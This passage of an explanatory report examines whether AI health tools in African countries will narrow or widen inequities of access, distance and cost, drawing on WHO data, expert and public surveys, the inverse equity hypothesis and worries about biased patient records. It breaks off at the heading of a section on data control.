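# AI and health inequities in African countries: access, geography and finances

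## Barriers to care in African countries and the AI tools proposed against them

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches African patients mostly through software on phones and clinic computers that answers health questions, advises nurses, sorts requests for doctors or reads X-rays. Many health workers, officials and funders expect this software to bring care to people who live far from a clinic or cannot afford to visit one. Others expect it to serve connected and better-off people first, or to matter less than staff, medicines and electricity. According to *Setting the scene*, the first chapter of the World Health Organization's Africa report for the year to June 2026, digital tools and AI could narrow the gap or widen it, and they risk widening it without deliberate investment in access.

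A health inequity is a difference in health, or in health resources, between groups that arises from the social conditions in which people live. For example, WHO notes that in its African Region, children who have never had a vaccine are concentrated in the poorest and most remote districts. This is an inequity because it results from where their parents live and what they earn. Higher death rates among old people than among young people are not by themselves an inequity.

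Three barriers produce much of the health inequity in African countries. There may be too few services and staff (access), the nearest ones may be too far away (geography), or the patient may not have the money (finances). In practice, these barriers overlap. A long trip costs a bus fare and a day's wages, and a nearby clinic is little help if it has no qualified staff. Distinguishing them is still useful because an AI tool can lower one barrier without changing the others.

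### Staff, distance and cost

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The average for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, is 3.9, thirteen times as many (OECD, *Indicator overview*).

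According to *Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden*, only 7.2% of the 5.1 million health workers in WHO's African Region in 2022 were doctors, while a third were nurses and 16.7% were community health workers. The region's 47 member countries are Algeria and most of the states south of the Sahara, but not Egypt, Morocco or Sudan. Community health workers have short training and give basic care and referrals where patients live. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, by the GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026), found that sub-Saharan Africa had the world's lowest density of workers in the health occupations other than community health work.

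Health worker density varies widely between countries in the WHO African Region. Asamani, Bediakon and colleagues (2024), in *State of the health workforce in the WHO African Region*, found a combined 27 doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists per 10,000 people across the region in 2022. The figure was 2.4 in Niger and the Central African Republic and 3.6 in Chad, compared with 78 in South Africa and 242 in Seychelles. The regional average is itself uncertain. Larbie (2026), in *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains*, reported newer WHO data that put it at 23.7 in 2024, below the 2022 estimate even though the workforce had grown. Within countries, staff cluster in cities, so Our World in Data warns that national densities give an incomplete picture of who can see a health worker.

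WHO estimates that its African Region has 46% of the health workers it needs. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) projects a shortage of 5.85 million workers by 2030, slightly below the earlier projection of 6.1 million. Part of the shortage is due to a lack of paid posts, since 943,000 trained health workers had no job in 2024. Larbie gives unemployment rates from 7.2% in some countries to 56% in others.

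Patients who overcome every other barrier and reach a health worker may still leave with the wrong medicine. In surveys that WHO reviewed, health workers correctly diagnosed about 62% of cases. Larbie reports that 40% of patients received treatment in line with guidelines, but WHO applies that figure only to correctly diagnosed cases, which would mean that about a quarter of all cases were treated in line with guidelines.

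To measure how far people live from care, researchers usually overlay maps of health facilities, people and roads and compute the quickest trip. *Access to emergency hospital care provided by the public sector* did this for 48 sub-Saharan countries and islands with data from 2015. About 71% of people lived within two hours of a public hospital by motor vehicle, and the other 287 million or so lived further away. The share within two hours was less than a quarter in South Sudan and more than 90% in Nigeria and Kenya.

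*Revealed versus potential spatial accessibility of healthcare and changing patterns* estimated that 99% of people in the United States could reach any healthcare facility by car in under 30 minutes, compared with 71% of South Africans, 56% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 54% of Nigerians, 39% of Tanzanians and 25% of Ethiopians. *Achieving universal electrification of rural healthcare facilities in sub-Saharan Africa* found that the differences between countries grow when people travel on foot. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, only about half the population could walk to a facility with electricity within an hour.

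Older people need care more often and travel less easily. *Mapping physical access to healthcare for older adults in sub-Saharan Africa* estimated that 15.9% of people aged 60 and over lived more than two hours from a health facility of any type (uncertainty range 10% to 24%). The share ranged from 0.4% in Burundi to 59.4% in Sudan. Access can also be poor in parts of well-served countries. *Travel time to health facilities in areas of outbreak potential* estimated that 98% of people in Nigeria at risk of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola, were within two hours of a facility, but found longer journeys in the states of Taraba, Yobe and Bayelsa.

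Cost is another barrier to care. Out-of-pocket payments, which patients make directly at the time of care, account for about 36% of health spending in the African Region, according to WHO. They exceed 25% of health spending in 31 member states, 50% in 11 and 70% in two, according to *Message from WHO Regional Director for Africa, Dr Mohamed Janabi*, a statement from December 2025.

In 2022, Janabi wrote, these payments caused financial hardship for more than 423 million people in Africa and pushed over 384 million into poverty or further into it. Under the definition of financial hardship in the World Bank's *Tracking Universal Health Coverage (UHC)* (2025), the larger figure also includes people who are not poor but pay a disproportionately large amount. Janabi gave no percentages, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Impoverishing payments affected 20% of the world's population in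 2022. Africa has nearly a quarter of the people affected, and WHO's African Region has about a seventh of the world's population. This suggests that the payments impoverished roughly a third of people in the Region, compared with a fifth worldwide.

WHO's *Health Financing* page still gives a much lower figure of 152 million people, or 13.7%. Africa Renewal's *Skyrocketing healthcare costs in Africa driving families into poverty* (2025) gives a similar number for 2019. The difference between the lower and higher figures isn't evidence of a trend, because the international indicator of financial hardship was redefined in 2025, and WHO's *Tracking Universal Health Coverage* (2025) applies the new definition to its whole series.

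Janabi says that within countries, women, children, older people and rural households carry the greatest burden, and the World Bank finds hardship concentrated among the poor. WHO acknowledges that it can break down too few of its headline indicators for the Region by sex, age, disability or place. Families that go without care because they cannot afford it spend nothing, so spending data do not count them among those in hardship. The 2022 figures also predate a drop of about a quarter in foreign aid for health in sub-Saharan Africa between 2024 and 2025.

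### Four kinds of tool

Many of the hopes for using AI to overcome these barriers extend older hopes for digital health. *Digital health and health equity* (Qoseem, Okesanya and colleagues, 2024) collects many of them, reviewing what phones, remote monitoring and AI might do for Africans with poor access to care. The review contains no trial of its own, so it is better evidence of what people expect than of what the tools achieve.

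AI-assisted telemedicine is a consultation by phone, video or text in which software helps, for example by asking the first questions, sorting patients by urgency or drafting advice for a clinician to check. It is mainly meant to reduce the need to travel. Qoseem and colleagues give the example of antenatal care, citing schedules with at least 14 contacts for a low-risk pregnancy. Each contact that moves to the phone saves a trip and some lost working hours, which also lowers the cost. Qoseem and colleagues also expect doctors in hard-to-reach areas to consult specialists by video. If the sorting lets one doctor deal with more patients, the tool also helps with staff shortages. But nobody can draw blood or hand over tablets by phone, so the patient may still have to travel afterwards.

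Phone messaging and chatbots are forms of mobile health, the delivery of health information or services through a phone. The simplest programs send appointment reminders, or advice matched to the week of pregnancy, by text or recorded voice. A chatbot also answers questions. Many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write in ordinary language, so a user can describe a worry in her own words instead of picking from a menu. These tools are meant to help people who have no one to ask or can't afford to ask, at least if they have a phone and, for most chatbots, an internet connection (only about 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024, according to WHO). Often no clinician takes part, which keeps the service cheap but means nobody catches a bad answer.

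Decision support is software that advises a health worker on diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to the worker. One example is AI Consult, which Agweyu and colleagues studied in 16 clinics of the Kenyan provider Penda Health. Its users are clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care and often have no senior colleague to consult. As the officer writes up a visit in the electronic medical record, an LLM processes the notes and returns recommendations automatically. A red alert appears if the model classes something in the notes as incorrect or harmful. The officer can follow the advice, change it or ignore it. The model cost about four US cents per patient to use. Earlier decision support systems ran on fixed rules and required a lot of data entry, which limited their effect.

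Decision-support software is meant to improve access to care by easing the shortage of skilled judgement at clinics that are already open. This shortage is serious. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. The software doesn't help patients get to a clinic. It reduces what they pay only if better decisions avoid an unnecessary drug, test or referral and the clinic passes on the saving.

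Some software has the narrower task of reading medical images or signals. Developers train it on examples with known diagnoses, and it then checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, for example, or screens retinal photographs, ultrasound scans or heart traces. It is meant to help where few people are trained to read these tests. *Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden* reports that the African Region had 94,752 specialist doctors of every kind across 47 countries in 2022, or 1.9% of its health workers. If a nurse can take the image at a district clinic and the software can read it there, the patient may not need to travel to the city where the radiologist works. The clinic would still need the equipment and the power to run it.

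### Absolute and relative gaps

A tool can lower a barrier for everybody and still leave poor people further behind. Whether it has done so can depend on whether researchers measure the absolute gap, which is the difference in percentage points between two groups, or the relative gap, which is the ratio of one group's figure to the other's. They often compare wealth quintiles, which divide a population's households into fifths from poorest to richest.

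In a hypothetical country, effective care for some illness reaches 80% of the richest fifth and 40% of the poorest fifth. An app then offers the same care to people who lack it, and half of the unserved rich and a tenth of the unserved poor take it up. Coverage rises by 10 percentage points among the rich, 20% of whom had no care, and by 6 points among the poor, 60% of whom had none. The last row of the table reverses the two uptake rates.

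| Hypothetical case | Richest fifth | Poorest fifth | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 2.00 |
| Half of the unserved rich and a tenth of the unserved poor use it | 90% | 46% | 44 points | 1.96 |
| A tenth of the unserved rich and half of the unserved poor use it | 82% | 70% | 12 points | 1.17 |

Everyone gains in both cases. When the rich take up the app faster, the absolute gap in access grows from 40 to 44 points while the ratio of rich to poor access falls slightly, so a supporter and a critic of the app could each cite a correct figure. The ratio rises if one instead counts people who go without care. Poor people were three times as likely as rich people to go without care before the app (60% against 20%) and are 5.4 times as likely afterwards (54% against 10%).

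Because many more of the poor lack care to begin with, the gap in coverage can narrow even when uptake is higher among the rich. With these starting figures, the absolute gap narrows once uptake among the unserved poor exceeds a third of uptake among the unserved rich, and the ratio of rich to poor coverage falls once it exceeds a sixth. The two measures disagree when uptake is 10% among the unserved poor and 50% among the unserved rich, because a fifth lies between these thresholds. The inverse equity hypothesis predicts that richer people get a new tool first, but in this country that widens the absolute gap only if uptake among the unserved rich is more than three times that among the unserved poor. The average gain in coverage does not show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. Across the two groups together, coverage rises by 8 points in the case where the absolute gap grows and by 16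 points in the case where it shrinks.

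## The case that AI will narrow the gap

People who expect AI to narrow health gaps in African countries mainly argue that it will help most where the need is greatest. A phone consultation helps someone who lives hours from a hospital more than someone who lives beside one, and software that speeds up a clinic's work helps most where the clinic has too few staff. *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025) quotes people who work on health and AI in Africa making this argument.

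The researchers recruited 50 experts from 445 volunteers between October 2023 and January 2024, and interviewed each by video for 90 minutes to two hours. The experts came from 17 countries, a few of them outside Africa. Twelve were doctors, 12 specialised in AI, 7 worked in public health and 19 in other parts of digital health. In November 2023, a survey company also surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, using a half-hour online questionnaire. The experts talked at length about gaps between groups. The survey questions were mainly about benefits to the respondent's country as a whole, so someone could answer hopefully and still expect the gap to grow.

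### From distance to need

The experts' first argument is that AI could help people who live far from health facilities. A Nigerian doctor living in a rural area said there was no hospital nearby and the trip to the nearest one was expensive. A doctor in Mauritius thought telemedicine could serve people in remote places, and that phone apps could bring information and services to those who can't get to a health facility. A community health worker in Kenya said people in underserved areas could use the same diagnostics as everyone else without having to pay for a trip.

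A Nigerian policy maker expected quicker diagnosis to reduce the hours patients spend in hospital. A Kenyan doctor thought it would also let overworked staff see more patients with fewer errors, reducing deaths where doctors are scarcest. Others hoped AI would make up for missing expertise. An Egyptian pharmacist expected diagnostic tools to compensate for part of the shortage of qualified staff, and a public health researcher in the United States described community health workers using a tool's predictions to decide whom to send to hospital.

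The last step in the argument is that better access narrows the gap. Another Nigerian doctor argued that the people who "would benefit most from faster and cheaper services are usually the disadvantaged". The arithmetic supports this if rich and poor people without care are equally likely to use the tool. In the hypothetical country described earlier, care reaches 80% of the richest fifth and 40% of the poorest fifth. If half of the people without care in each group use the new app, coverage rises by 10 percentage points among the rich and 30 among the poor, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20. The poor gain three times as much because three times as many of them had no care. The gap would shrink even if uptake were somewhat lower among the poor. The doctor's conclusion therefore depends on how many disadvantaged people would get the faster and cheaper service, and the experts expressed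 hopes about this but gave no data.

They were also vague about why the service would be cheaper. One plausible reason is that software costs little to run once it exists. AI Consult in Kenya, for example, costs a few cents per patient. A doctoral candidate in the United States gave another reason, that existing programmes already keep costs down by using chatbots and phones to sort patients in both towns and the countryside.

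Some people avoid a clinic they could easily reach because they fear being judged. The Nigerian doctor who expected the disadvantaged to gain most also thought AI could give anonymous, confidential help to people seeking abortions and to sexual minorities. A machine-learning engineer had seen users ask a chatbot things they were afraid to ask anyone else. One user worried that using an HIV-positive sister's toothbrush might be a problem.

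Others cannot use health information because they cannot read or do not speak the language it is in. The doctor in Mauritius hoped that AI would translate medical information for people who do not speak their country's dominant language. A Ghanaian doctor pointed out that many people who cannot read or write could still talk to a tool that understood African languages. For most languages, this depends on future tools. According to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, leading models effectively serve only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages.

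King and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, heard similar hopes from 59 people in discussions about AI in maternal, sexual and reproductive health between 2022 and 2025. Participants expected AI to fill in where skilled staff are not always present, especially in rural areas, and to direct scarce care to the patients who most need it. A man at a Kenyan non-governmental organisation (NGO) said it used to answer patients' questions in the order they arrived, so an urgent one could wait behind 90 that were not. Software that sorts questions by urgency removes that delay without new staff. A manager in Tanzania wanted to predict which women and children need specialised care, instead of offering everyone the same services and messages.

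This kind of sorting helps the users who are in most danger. It narrows the gap between rich and poor only if poor women use the service.

### Doubts among the same experts

The experts in *Nteasee* were far from sure that AI would help the people they hoped it would help. Asiedu and colleagues asked them which characteristics would cause a health AI tool to perform differently for some groups in Africa. Most of the experts (71%) rated every characteristic on the list as likely or very likely to have this effect. Literacy, race, language, rural or urban location and national income ranked highest. Three of these five concern groups the experts hoped to help, namely people who cannot read, speakers of minority languages and people who live in the countryside.

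The Nigerian doctor who expected the disadvantaged to benefit most also warned that developers train AI on data from people who are already better off, which risks "further disadvantaging the disadvantaged social class". A public health researcher said that patients need a smartphone to use a chatbot. An engineer in Zimbabwe said that some apps in remote areas work offline and send their data when a connection is available, but that an AI tool that needs a real-time connection would be impossible to use there. A Kenyan policy analyst wanted developers to balance profit against reaching the people "who need it the most".

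These hopes and doubts may both be justified, because a tool can work worse for a group and still add more to that group's care if the group has little other care. Suppose that a chatbot answers a city woman correctly 95% of the time and a village woman 80% of the time. The village woman may still gain more, because the city woman could have asked a doctor. She may also come to more harm, since nobody nearby is likely to catch a wrong answer. Whether the benefit or the harm is larger depends on how serious the errors are and what the village woman would have done without the chatbot. When the survey asked people about a similar trade-off, whether they would use an AI tool that was less accurate for some group, 33% said they would, 35% said it depended and 31% said they would not.

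Several experts thought the chatbot should not answer patients. One suggested using it to prepare patients for a visit, and another wanted it to give options to a physician, who would then decide. Either approach would be safer but would lose some of the chatbot's benefit, because patients who still have to see a physician may still have to travel.

### What the surveyed public expected

The public was more hopeful than the experts. About 98% of respondents saw at least some benefit from AI for people in their country, but most expected rich countries to benefit more.

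| Answer in the 2023 survey | Share of the 672 respondents |
|---|---|
| AI has high benefits for people in their country | 64% |
| AI has some benefits for people in their country | 34% |
| AI is likely to be a force for health empowerment in their country | 72% |
| They would probably trust a health intervention that used AI | 74–78% |
| They have some concern about AI in health | 89% |
| They are at least moderately concerned | 47% |
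| AI will probably empower high-income countries at Africa's expense | 66% |
| They see some connection between AI and colonialism | 45% |

At least 64% of respondents both saw a benefit for their own country and expected rich countries to gain at Africa's expense, since the two shares add up to 164%. These beliefs are compatible, because a country can gain from a technology and still fall further behind. The question about rich countries concerned technological and economic power in general, so the answers aren't forecasts about health. Neither answer shows what respondents thought would happen to the gap between rich and poor within their own country, though some raised it in their written comments. One Nigerian respondent worried that most Africans know little about new technologies.

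Experts and the public also differed on trust in foreign AI. Many experts expected Africans to distrust it because of colonial history, but foreign origin mattered less to the survey's respondents than the experts had feared. The researchers tested something close to the experts' expectation by describing a company that wanted to collect people's data to build AI tools. A random half of the respondents read that the company was international, and the other half read that it was based in their own country. Positive ratings were about 5% higher on average for the local company. High concern about privacy was 56% for the international company and 46% for the local one, but ratings on colonialism and exploitation did not differ significantly.

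High trust in AI tools supports the optimists' case only if the tools are accurate. Survey respondents saw a real chatbot's answer to someone with three days of fever, headache, night sweats and vomiting. The chatbot advised seeing a doctor soon and listed possible causes, including flu, food poisoning, a reaction to medicine, autoimmune disease and cancer. It did not mention malaria, which commonly causes these symptoms in most of the surveyed countries. Even so, 61% of respondents rated the answer fully accurate, and 79% thought the right diagnosis was on the list. Asiedu and colleagues point out that such ratings measure how people perceive an answer, not its accuracy. Today's models are much better than this 2023 chatbot, but people who cannot judge an answer still cannot tell which model to trust.

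In a second version of the example, the person lived in a village. The chatbot added advice on finding free or discounted care, and suggested asking neighbours for a loan to see a doctor or for help with transport to a clinic. The advice was sensible, but the villager still needed to get the money and transport.

### The people nobody asked

Survey participants had to have finished secondary school, be able to read complex technical English "very well" and be at least somewhat familiar with the term AI. Asiedu and colleagues set these requirements to get well-informed answers to a demanding questionnaire. In the resulting sample, 70% had a university degree, 87% were under 40 and 60% were men. The survey was also online, which excluded the roughly 62% of Africans who, by WHO's figures, were still not using the internet a year later.

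The survey therefore left out most of the people the experts expected to gain. A farmer who cannot read, or a mother who speaks only a local language, could not have answered it. The researchers aimed for a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation among people who could have taken part. Consistent with these exclusions, most respondents did not expect an AI tool to work differently for them than for others, and 32% thought their literacy would make it work better. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend that future studies interview people in person and in local languages.

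The experts spoke for the missing groups, but they were not a cross-section of African health workers. The researchers found them through their own networks, AI groups and social media, and 31 of the 50 worked in AI or digital health. The analysis sorts their views into themes without counting how many experts held each one, so readers can't tell whether 10 or 40 of them supported the argument that links distance to need.

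Google, which sells AI, funded the study, and all ten authors work or have worked there. They still published answers that are awkward for a technology company, including those on colonialism. The entry rules probably did more than the funding to make the survey's results look hopeful.

King and colleagues had a different mix of participants but some of the same problems. They recruited 16 people at a workshop on AI for development, interviewed 10 experts, held a focus group with 7 members of a Ugandan community advisory board and invited 26 people to workshops on AI in reproductive health. Everyone spoke English. The board members, who included a nurse, a retired teacher and a community leader, heard a 45-minute presentation on AI before giving their opinions. Partway through, the researchers noticed that the participants were similar to them in age, education and exposure to AI, and they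 included younger people later.

When asked who would gain most from AI, the participants named rural people, who have little access to ordinary services, and adolescents, who take up technology quickly. They also named highly literate people, because so many AI tools work through text. A Ugandan community leader added fishermen, who move around too much to rely on one clinic. If these participants are right, the same tool could narrow the gap between town and country while widening the gap between people who can read and people who can't.

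Every group of participants also named weak internet access and unreliable electricity as limits, and some asked for models that run offline. One workshop participant who wanted AI for mothers and young people warned that it is "not a silver bullet for all our health system problems".

Other studies of people's expectations add little about who would benefit. *Developing a Responsible AI Framework for Healthcare in Low Resource Countries*, a 2025 case study of Nepal and Ghana, surveyed 85 people, about half of them health professionals. Most expected AI to improve patient care, which is an expectation about average quality. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 AI researchers and innovators, 7 of them in African countries. The interviewees did discuss inequality, and the study concludes that developers who ignore gaps in access and literacy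 risk making inequalities worse. The interviewees were all grantees of Canada's International Development Research Centre, which also funded the study itself and the hub behind King and colleagues' study.

Health ministers also worry that AI could deepen their countries' dependence on foreign companies and donors unless governments keep ownership of the systems and data. The public health organisation Vital Strategies reports this concern, drawing on interviews with more than two dozen ministers, international organisations and other prominent figures in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also reports that countries are already using AI to save lives.

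### The argument against waiting

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, argues that bringing AI to Africa late would deepen inequality. He spoke in Rwanda on 22 July 2026, as reported in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). He said that if AI follows its normal course, the profit motive, customers' ability to pay and the location of data centres will keep it in rich countries, which "would be a great injustice". He wants African health workers to get it early because they are the most overloaded in the world, so tools that help them make decisions and run services would save many lives.

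His argument implies that choosing to delay a tool can also do harm. Suppose a useful tool spreads through rich countries for ten years before it reaches Rwanda. During those years the gap between Rwanda and those countries grows, and people die whom the tool could have saved, even if Rwandans eventually benefit more than anyone else. This reasoning holds only if the tool does more good than harm when it arrives. A tool introduced early has usually had less testing, and the clinics using it have fewer people to notice its mistakes. The case for speed is therefore strongest for tools that have already done well in trials under African conditions.

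Gates expects that AI can narrow the gap if governments and donors act soon. Many pessimists disagree, but he shares their view of what markets will do. His 2023 essay on GatesNotes, *The Age of AI has begun*, argued that market forces would not naturally produce AI that helps the poorest and that "the opposite is more likely". In August 2026 he wrote that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice (Pringle, 2026). The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) puts the time for the crucial decisions at 12 to 18 months. It adds that the tools must work in every language and use local data, and that countries need the expertise to shape the tools themselves.

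AI tools for health workers could address some of the experts' doubts by helping patients who can't use a chatbot themselves because they have no phone or internet connection, or cannot read. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Gates describes meeting Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Mwulire, Rwanda. She visits people at home and has to judge whether a fever is dangerous, often without tests or a doctor to consult. AI on her phone could help her recognise a dangerous pattern, know when to refer a patient and anticipate which medicines will run short. Patients would benefit only if their health worker has a working phone and visits them.

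African officials also make this case. Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, considers AI the third major discovery to transform medicine, after vaccines and antibiotics, and Gates agrees (Fortune, 2026). Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, told Reuters in January 2026 that her country wanted AI to reduce the burden on health workers, improve care and reach more patients. In *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026), Gates and Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, suggest that poorer countries may overtake richer ones.

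Gates also points to the shortage of staff. When he announced Horizon 1000, a programme with OpenAI to bring AI to African health systems, he said that training alone could not close sub-Saharan Africa's shortage of nearly six million health workers, as GeekWire (2026) reported. This argument is persuasive for places that have no trained people to hire, but weaker where many trained health workers are unemployed because there is no money for their salaries.

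The Gates Foundation's leaders have differed in tone about how much AI can offset cuts in aid. The foundation estimates that global development assistance for health fell by just under 27% in 2025. Bill Gates told Reuters in January that AI could help get progress "back on track". In September, the foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in health, education and farming around the world (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, was more cautious than Gates, saying that AI efficiencies could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

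Gates's argument about timing mostly compares rich countries with poor ones, whereas the experts in *Nteasee* were also thinking about differences within African countries. If hospitals in Kigali and Boston get a tool at the same time, Rwanda keeps pace with the United States, but villages like Mwulire may still wait years for it. Suzman comes closer to the experts' concern in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), where he writes that progress is never automatic and requires data systems that show whom an innovation reaches and whom it leaves behind.

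## The case that AI will widen the gap

Some critics expect AI to widen health gaps in African countries because earlier medical advances reached better-off people first. Others worry that software will learn about health needs from the records of people who already get care, or that foreign companies and governments will control the data and take most of the benefit. These arguments depend on different facts, so one could be right even if another is wrong.

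### Better-off people get new care first

Tudor Hart (1971) wrote in *The inverse care law* that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most, and that this is more true the more care depends on the market. Tudor Hart, a general practitioner in a Welsh mining village, was a fierce critic of market forces in medicine, according to Warren (2018) in *Julian Tudor Hart*. If he was right, an AI service sold to whoever can pay will go mostly to people who already have doctors, and the same service offered free through public clinics will be distributed more equally.

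The inverse care law describes who has care at a given time, but not what happens as a new treatment spreads. *Explaining trends in inequities* (Victora, Vaughan and colleagues, 2000) proposed the inverse equity hypothesis to explain this. The hypothesis is that a new health programme reaches richer families first, so the health gap between rich and poor grows. The gap narrows later, once richer families are close to the lowest achievable rates of illness and death and poorer families get the programme too.

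The hypothesis came from research on children in Pelotas, Brazil. Researchers examined every baby born in hospital there in 1982 and 1993 and interviewed the mothers (Victora, Barros and Vaughan, 2000, *The impact of health interventions on inequalities*).

In a much larger test, *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017) used 286 national surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2015 to calculate the share of births in each wealth quintile that took place in a health facility. They also built an index of where the inequality came from, which is positive if the richest fifth has pulled ahead of everyone else and negative if the poorest fifth has fallen behind.

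The results fitted the hypothesis. In countries where few women gave birth in health facilities, coverage had risen quickly among the richest fifth, and the other groups were well behind. The absolute gap was widest where national coverage was around 50%. Where it was about 60% or higher, the middle groups had largely caught up, and it was mainly the poorest fifth that lagged behind.

Some of this rise and fall is arithmetic, because there can be no gap when nobody has a service or when everybody does. The result also doesn't show how long the change takes. A country can stay at 30% coverage for decades while its poorest people wait. Facility birth may be an extreme case, since *Analyses of inequalities in RMNCH*, a study of reproductive, maternal and child health, singles it out as especially unequal. A phone service might spread more evenly because nobody has to travel to it, or less evenly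 because users need a phone.

If chatbots follow the same path, most African countries are still at the stage where the absolute gap grows, because most Africans are not yet online. The relative gap may already be shrinking.

The argument holds for health care, as well as for chatbot use, only if two more things are true. First, uptake must differ greatly between rich and poor people without care, by more than a factor of three in the hypothetical country described earlier. Differences in phone ownership could be large enough to cause that. Second, the tool must improve the care of the rich. Someone with a good doctor may use a chatbot every day without becoming healthier, in which case AI use becomes more unequal without widening the gap in health.

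The usual reply is that governments can choose whom to serve first. In *Making health systems more equitable*, Gwatkin, Bhuiya and Victora (2004) agreed that health systems consistently give more and better services to the well-off. They expected this to continue without a concerted effort, but did not think it inevitable. Victora had helped propose the inverse equity hypothesis, which is therefore better read as a prediction about programmes not designed to reach the poor.

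*Wealth-related inequalities in the coverage of reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health* compared rich and poor people's use of a set of basic services in 36 African countries, using surveys up to 2016. Richer groups had higher coverage in every country, but the gap was very large in Nigeria and Ethiopia and almost absent in Ghana and Malawi. Malawi is one of the world's poorest countries, so a country does not have to become rich before its poor people get nearly the same basic services as everyone else. However, these services were long established, while most AI tools are new.

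South Africa has an AI programme that does not depend on patients' phones. Rennie Naidoo, who studies information systems in South Africa, describes it in *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), which the vaccine alliance Gavi republished. By December 2024 the programme's 33 mobile clinics, where software helps check chest X-rays for tuberculosis, had covered more than 450,000 people. A government can send such clinics to the poorest districts first, but the total doesn't show whether South Africa did so or how many of the people screened were poor.

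### Records that leave out people without care

Naidoo's own worry is that many health tools learn from patient records, which exist only if someone reached a clinic and the clinic stored the visit in usable form. People in rural and poor communities are less likely to have complete records, partly because they get less care and partly because computer systems in different facilities and provinces often don't connect. A system that learns from these records can underestimate how much care people need when they have received little of it.

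Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people with high blood pressure. In the district near a hospital, 800 of them have a clinic record, and in the remote district 200 do. A model that predicts need from recorded cases will rate the first district as four times as needy. If the health ministry has medicine for 1,000 people and follows the model, it sends enough for 800 people to the first district and 200 to the second, although both have the same number of patients. The remote clinic then runs out sooner, more of its patients stop coming, and the district looks even healthier in next year's records.

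Naidoo cites 2019 research on a similar problem in the United States, where health systems used an algorithm to pick out patients for additional care. The algorithm used past spending on a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with comparable needs, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores and was less likely to pick them. Even perfectly accurate predictions of spending would not have prevented this mistake, because the algorithm should have been predicting need instead.

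Naidoo uses this American case as an analogy. It shows that the error can occur in a real health system, but it is not evidence that any African system has made it. Spending might be an even worse guide to need in countries where patients pay for much of their own care, since people too poor to pay spend nothing however ill they are.

The research behind the article is also more cautious than the article's phrase "we found" suggests. *Algorithmic governance in artificial intelligence-driven health systems* (Naidoo and Naidoo, 2026) is a commentary that sets out a framework and contains no new data. It discusses the algorithms that some countries used to set priorities for COVID-19 vaccines. Without measuring either effect, Naidoo and Naidoo write that marginalised groups "would have faced" barriers such as limited internet access, and that the data "may have" under-reported rural areas.

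Their other examples show more ways a choice of measure can favour cities. If planners rank people by economic productivity, money goes to working-age people in towns and away from people with disabilities or chronic illness, who are more common in poorer regions. Tracking an outbreak through the genes of the virus or bacterium requires sequencing machines, a stable internet connection and trained staff, which are mostly in large hospitals and national institutes. Laboratories may therefore sequence samples from a rural outbreak late or never, so officials know less about how it spreads.

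*The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), by Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, reports that most African patients' records are still on paper, especially in poorer countries and rural areas. Scanners are mostly in cities, and people without money or a nearby laboratory may never have a blood test. A wealthy patient in a capital can have years of digital scans and test results, while a farmer with the same disease has a few lines in a paper register.

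The danger from missing patient records is greatest in software that ranks districts or patients, or that forecasts how much medicine a clinic will use, because it counts missing patients as healthy. Software that reads the X-ray of a patient who is already in the room doesn't need to estimate how many sick people stayed at home. It may still be less accurate for groups that were rare in its training data, which is a separate problem. Ranking software widens the gap in this way only if officials follow its ranking and the ranking is worse than the method it replaces. A ministry that already sends medicine wherever clinics report the most patients makes the same mistake without AI.

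Critics and optimists largely agree that the remedy is to use local data. Naidoo suggests testing a screening tool in the rural and urban clinics that will use it. If it misses more cases in one group, the developers can adjust it and test it again. In *Equitable intelligence for Africa*, Bain and Njei (2025) go further and argue that AI becomes a tool for equity only when African researchers train it on African data.

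Local data can correct a model only if they include people who do not come to clinics, and a ministry learns nothing about them by adding another million clinic records. Household surveys are a better check, because interviewers also visit people who never sought care. The test of the inverse equity hypothesis depended on such surveys, which count births both at home and in hospital. Asiedu and colleagues describe them as among the continent's largest sources of health data that cover many years, but warn that people's own reports can be unreliable. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) backed one of the main series of these surveys, and the US government has since dismantled the agency.

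### Who controls the data and who gains

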